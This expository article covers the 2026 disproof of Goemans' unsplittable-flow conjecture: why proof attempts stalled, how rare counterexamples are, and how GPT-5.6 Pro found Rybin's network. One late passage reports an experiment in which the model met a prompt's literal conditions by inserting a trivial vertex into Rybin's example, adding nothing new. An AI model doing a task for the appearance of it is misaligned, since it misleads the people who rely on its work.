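The conjecture stayed open for 26 years, even though anyone can check the counterexample by hand in a few minutes. The computer-checked proof by Ramos and colleagues is dated 22 July 2026, the same day as Rybin's announcement. In the public discussion that followed, people asked why nobody had found such a small network before. One reason is that specialists had mostly been trying to prove the conjecture. Another is that counterexamples are rare, though less rare than the published figures suggest.

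### The effort went into proofs

Published work on the conjecture consists mainly of special cases and weaker bounds. Martens, Salazar and Skutella ran computations, but they used their own method for decomposing flows and reported that the results supported the conjecture. No systematic search for a counterexample seems to have appeared in print before 2026. Someone may still have tried, since people rarely publish failed searches.

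Researchers took proofs of special cases as encouragement. In 2023, Traub and colleagues called their theorems for planar networks "a further positive sign" for Goemans' conjecture and the two-sided conjecture. But their planar theorem with costs allows twice the overload that Goemans' conjecture does, so the conjecture could still be false for planar networks, and it fails on Rybin's network, which is planar.

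For general networks, there was little positive evidence. Traub and colleagues wrote that proving the conjecture with any fixed multiple of $d_{\max}$ "would likely be considered a breakthrough". Two years later, Swamy and colleagues wrote that "only limited progress has been made" despite extensive work. They were still looking for a proof, and suggested going through the two-sided conjecture, which also turned out to be false.

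These remarks describe how hard the problem was, but they could also have been a reason to doubt the conjecture. If nobody can show that an overload of $100\,d_{\max}$ is enough, there is little reason to believe that $d_{\max}$ is enough.

### Where the proofs got stuck

In an MIT project, Cho and Wein tried to extend the slot method of Shmoys and Tardos, which proves the conjecture for two-layer networks, to networks with three layers.

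In a two-layer network, each path crosses one shared arc, so a demand needs one slot. In a three-layer network, a path crosses two shared arcs before the last arc to the terminal, so a demand needs a slot on each. Cho and Wein call such a pair of slots a fork. The task is to choose one fork for every terminal, at minimum cost, without using any slot twice.

The slot method works because the corresponding problem with single slots always has a whole-number solution that is as cheap as any fractional one. Cho and Wein found that this is not true for forks. In their example, one terminal has an expensive fork and a cheap one, and the other has three forks, each of which shares a slot with the cheap fork. A whole-number solution must therefore use the expensive fork. A fractional solution can send a third of the second terminal's demand through each of its forks, which leaves room for the cheap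 fork to carry a third of the first terminal's demand.

This example did not rule out the approach, because its forks do not come from an actual network. But Cho and Wein also proved more generally that, even without costs, a method can fail if it fixes which paths carry each terminal's goods in the fractional flow and then chooses among those paths. The three-terminal example by Traub and colleagues also illustrates this limitation.

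An example with two terminals, each with demand 1, shows this. Each terminal has three separate paths that carry 1/3 each, and every path to the first terminal shares an arc with every path to the second. Choosing one path per terminal therefore always puts 2 units on a shared arc whose limit is 5/3. Cho and Wein write that Goemans already knew of this limitation.

The slot method could handle costs, but it relied on a fixed assignment of goods to paths. The 1999 algorithm needs no such assignment, but it ignores costs. Cho and Wein also thought of choosing that algorithm's cycles to keep the cost from rising, but Skutella's example with six terminals had already ruled this out.

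We now know that the conjecture is false for four-layer networks, so no method could have proved it for every number of layers. Adding vertices along the longer arcs of Rybin's network makes every arc lead from one layer to the next, with the terminals forming the fourth layer. This changes neither the choice of paths nor their costs, so the network is still a counterexample.

### How rare are counterexamples?

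Ge and colleagues argue that a blind search had little chance, because it would have to choose a network, demands, a fractional flow and costs at once. Seven labelled vertices allow 42 arcs and therefore $2^{42}$ networks, more than 4 trillion. If we fix an order of the vertices and allow only forward arcs, there are 21 possible arcs and $2^{21}$ networks, about 2.1 million.

Even on a network that admits a counterexample, most choices of demands, flows and costs don't give one. Ge and colleagues calculated that if these are picked at random on Rybin's network, with costs on only three arcs, about 1 choice in 1.2 million gives a counterexample.

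The search is easier than this figure suggests, because nobody needs to guess the costs. Given the demands and the fractional flow, a linear program either finds suitable costs or shows that there are none. If we repeat Ge and colleagues' calculation without the random costs, about 1 choice in 2,500 satisfies the four inequalities for a counterexample.

We can also reduce the number of networks. If the last three vertices are the terminals and have no outgoing arcs, there are 18 possible arcs and $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ networks. Each terminal has at most eight paths, so no network has more than 512 unsplittable flows. Trying 2,500 random choices on every network would take about 650 million tests, and we would expect one success on Rybin's network alone.

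In a search published in 2014, Skutella checked hundreds of millions of cases for a counterexample to the ring conjecture, so a search of the size needed here was probably feasible years before 2026. But whoever ran it would have had to choose seven vertices and three terminals without knowing that a counterexample existed. The ring problem was easier in this respect because the network was fixed and only the demands and the split routing varied.

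Trying small numbers by hand would not have helped much. Demands such as 1, 2 and 4 cannot give a counterexample, because each divides the next. On Rybin's network, there is also no counterexample with whole-number demands and path flows if the largest demand is 8 or less.

We can derive this from formulas that ChatGPT found while working with the theory of Ge and colleagues. Let the free flows be

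$$f_1 = d_1 - d_2, \qquad f_2 = 2d_2 - d_{\max} - 1, \qquad f_3 = d_3 - d_2.$$

The two sides of each of the first three inequalities then differ by exactly 1, the smallest possible difference between whole numbers. No other whole-number flows give a larger sum of shares. The sum is largest when $d_1 = d_3 = d_{\max}$, and it then exceeds 1 exactly when

$$\frac{2d_2}{d_{\max}} + \frac{d_{\max}+1}{d_2} \;<\; 3.$$

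The product of the two terms on the left is $2(d_{\max}+1)/d_{\max}$, whatever the value of $d_2$. Two positive numbers with a given product have the smallest sum when they are equal, so the left-hand side is at least $2\sqrt{2(d_{\max}+1)/d_{\max}}$. This bound is below 3 only if $d_{\max} > 8$. The largest demand therefore cannot be smaller than the 9 in the example with demands of 9, 7 and 9.

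### Why networks built from parts fail

One can try to design a counterexample instead of searching at random. The obvious way is to build small parts, often called gadgets, that each prevent certain paths from being used together, and then connect them. This is difficult because connecting the gadgets creates new paths.

Suppose a designer plans two routes for a terminal $t$, one through $a$, $x$ and $b$, and the other through $c$, $x$ and $d$. Because both pass through $x$, the terminal can also be reached through $a$, $x$ and $d$ or through $c$, $x$ and $b$. If two routes meet at $k$ vertices along the way, there are $2^{k+1}$ paths instead of two. A demand can also start along a route meant for another terminal. Any of these extra paths may avoid the arc where the designer wanted a conflict, or the arc that was supposed to make the route expensive.

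The conflicts in Afrasyab's construction remain even with borrowed routes, because any such route to an additional terminal must cross a special arc just before its final arc. But borrowed routes make a low-cost routing possible, so the network with five main and five additional terminals is not a counterexample.

Rybin's network avoids the problem. Its zero-cost arcs form a tree, and each positive-cost arc leads directly to a terminal, so exactly two paths lead to each terminal.

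### Four prompts and five hours

Rybin first asked GPT-5.6 Pro for a structured counterexample to the "general (non-planar) case" of the conjecture, although the network eventually found is planar. The next two prompts were instructions to continue and to develop a clear strategy based on a deeper understanding of the problem. The fourth began, "It's enough of partial results." None of the prompts contained a mathematical idea, but in all of them Rybin asked for a counterexample rather than a proof.

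The model reasoned for about 53, 89, 94 and 88 minutes, or 5 hours and 24 minutes in total. Ge and colleagues reconstructed its search from the public transcript.

In the first round, the model designed gadgets and tried to combine them. For each candidate, it tested whether the fractional flow lay outside the convex hull of the admissible unsplittable flows. It reported testing 7,248 small layered networks and 378 larger random ones, without success. Some constructions seemed to work until the model included the extra paths created by connecting the gadgets. A few thousand tests are not many, since only about 1 in 2,500 random choices works even on Rybin's network.

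In the second and third rounds, the model showed that a counterexample cannot have equal demands, which was already known, and explained why one of its two-terminal constructions had failed. These results suggested but did not prove that a counterexample would need several different demands and a conflict involving the whole network.

The seven-vertex network appeared in the fourth round, in the model's last answer. The transcript does not show how the model found it. Ge and colleagues think the earlier failures may have left only a few plausible designs, but this is a guess.

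The rest of the answer is easier to follow. The model gave the two outer terminals the same demand, 1, and the middle one a smaller demand $\beta$. It sent a share $r$ of each outer demand and a share $q$ of the middle one along the free paths. A counterexample then only needs

$$\beta(1-q) > r, \qquad 2r + \beta q < 1, \qquad 2r + q > 1.$$

The values $\beta = 2/3$, $r = 1/3$ and $q = 2/5$ satisfy all three. Multiplying the demands by 15 makes every path flow a whole number and gives Rybin's instance.

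The model put costs on only three arcs, and its output did not include a reason for this choice. Ge and colleagues later proved that if any nonnegative costs give a counterexample for a flow on this network, then costs on those three arcs alone can also give one for that flow.

Ge and colleagues believe that a person could have carried out each of these steps, but would have found it much harder to keep going through so many failures. AI also helped disprove other conjectures that year. Bérczi and colleagues mention Muffatti's disproof of a conjecture that Liu and Reis had made only in 2025, and Ge and colleagues list AI-assisted counterexamples in geometry and probability. The timing of Rybin's discovery therefore probably owes as much to the new tools as to anything special about Goemans' conjecture.

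### Could people have found it with trees and shortcuts?

Ge and colleagues also describe a method that, in their view, could have led a person to a counterexample fairly quickly:

1. Start with a tree, in which each terminal has only one path. The conjecture holds there because the fractional flow cannot split anything.
2. Add shortcuts that lead directly to terminals. Each starts at an earlier vertex on the terminal's path, so the terminal now has exactly two paths.
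3. Work out which tree paths an admissible flow can use together. Then check whether the fractional shares can lie outside the convex hull of these combinations.

They gave their theory to GPT-5.6 Pro and asked it to apply the method to many different trees, with three to five terminals and at most twelve vertices. In about 62 minutes, it listed 10,045 essentially different ways to choose a tree and the starting points of its shortcuts. It found counterexamples for about a quarter of them:

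| Terminals | Trees with shortcuts | Counterexample found | Different tree shapes among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 44 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 782 | 212 | 24 |
| 5 | 9,219 | 2,317 | 67 |
| Total | 10,045 | 2,535 | 94 |

A separate program checked all 2,535 counterexamples with exact arithmetic. More of the candidates may be counterexamples, because the model tried only finitely many demands and flows for each one.

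The 44 candidates with three terminals lead to only five different systems of load limits, and the six successful candidates all have the same system as Rybin's network. A computer that tried a few thousand random demands and flows for each system would probably have found a counterexample almost immediately.

It is less clear that anyone would have chosen this family of networks. Ge and colleagues found their first tree by removing the arcs that have a cost from Rybin's network, and they admit that "it is easy to be wise after the event". Their experiments cannot settle the question because the model always had Rybin's counterexample.

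In one experiment, the model was given the problem and Rybin's example, but not the theory, and asked for a counterexample on a network that did not contain Rybin's. It inserted a vertex $q$, replaced the arcs from $s$ to $t_1$ and $t_2$ with a branch through $q$, and kept all of Rybin's numbers. This met the literal conditions of the prompt but added nothing. With the theory, the model found a five-terminal network with a different pattern of conflicts. The comparison suggests that the theory helps a model move away from a known example, but it is little evidence of whether someone could have found the first example without a theory.

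The older literature has better evidence. Skutella's 2002 paper, which reported the conjecture, also contains the network for the Knapsack problem described earlier. In that network, each terminal has both a private arc with a cost and a free path through a shared arc. The network is already a tree with shortcuts, but a single shared arc is not enough for a counterexample. We get Rybin's network from the three-terminal version by replacing the shared arc with a chain of three arcs, letting one terminal branch off one step earlier, and starting another terminal's shortcut one step later.

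The ingredients had been in print for more than two decades, but nothing indicated that these particular changes were worth trying. Ge and colleagues point out that a researcher could easily have given up after a few failures. With three terminals, 38 of the 44 candidates gave no counterexample, and someone who believed the conjecture might well have taken each failure as further support for it.
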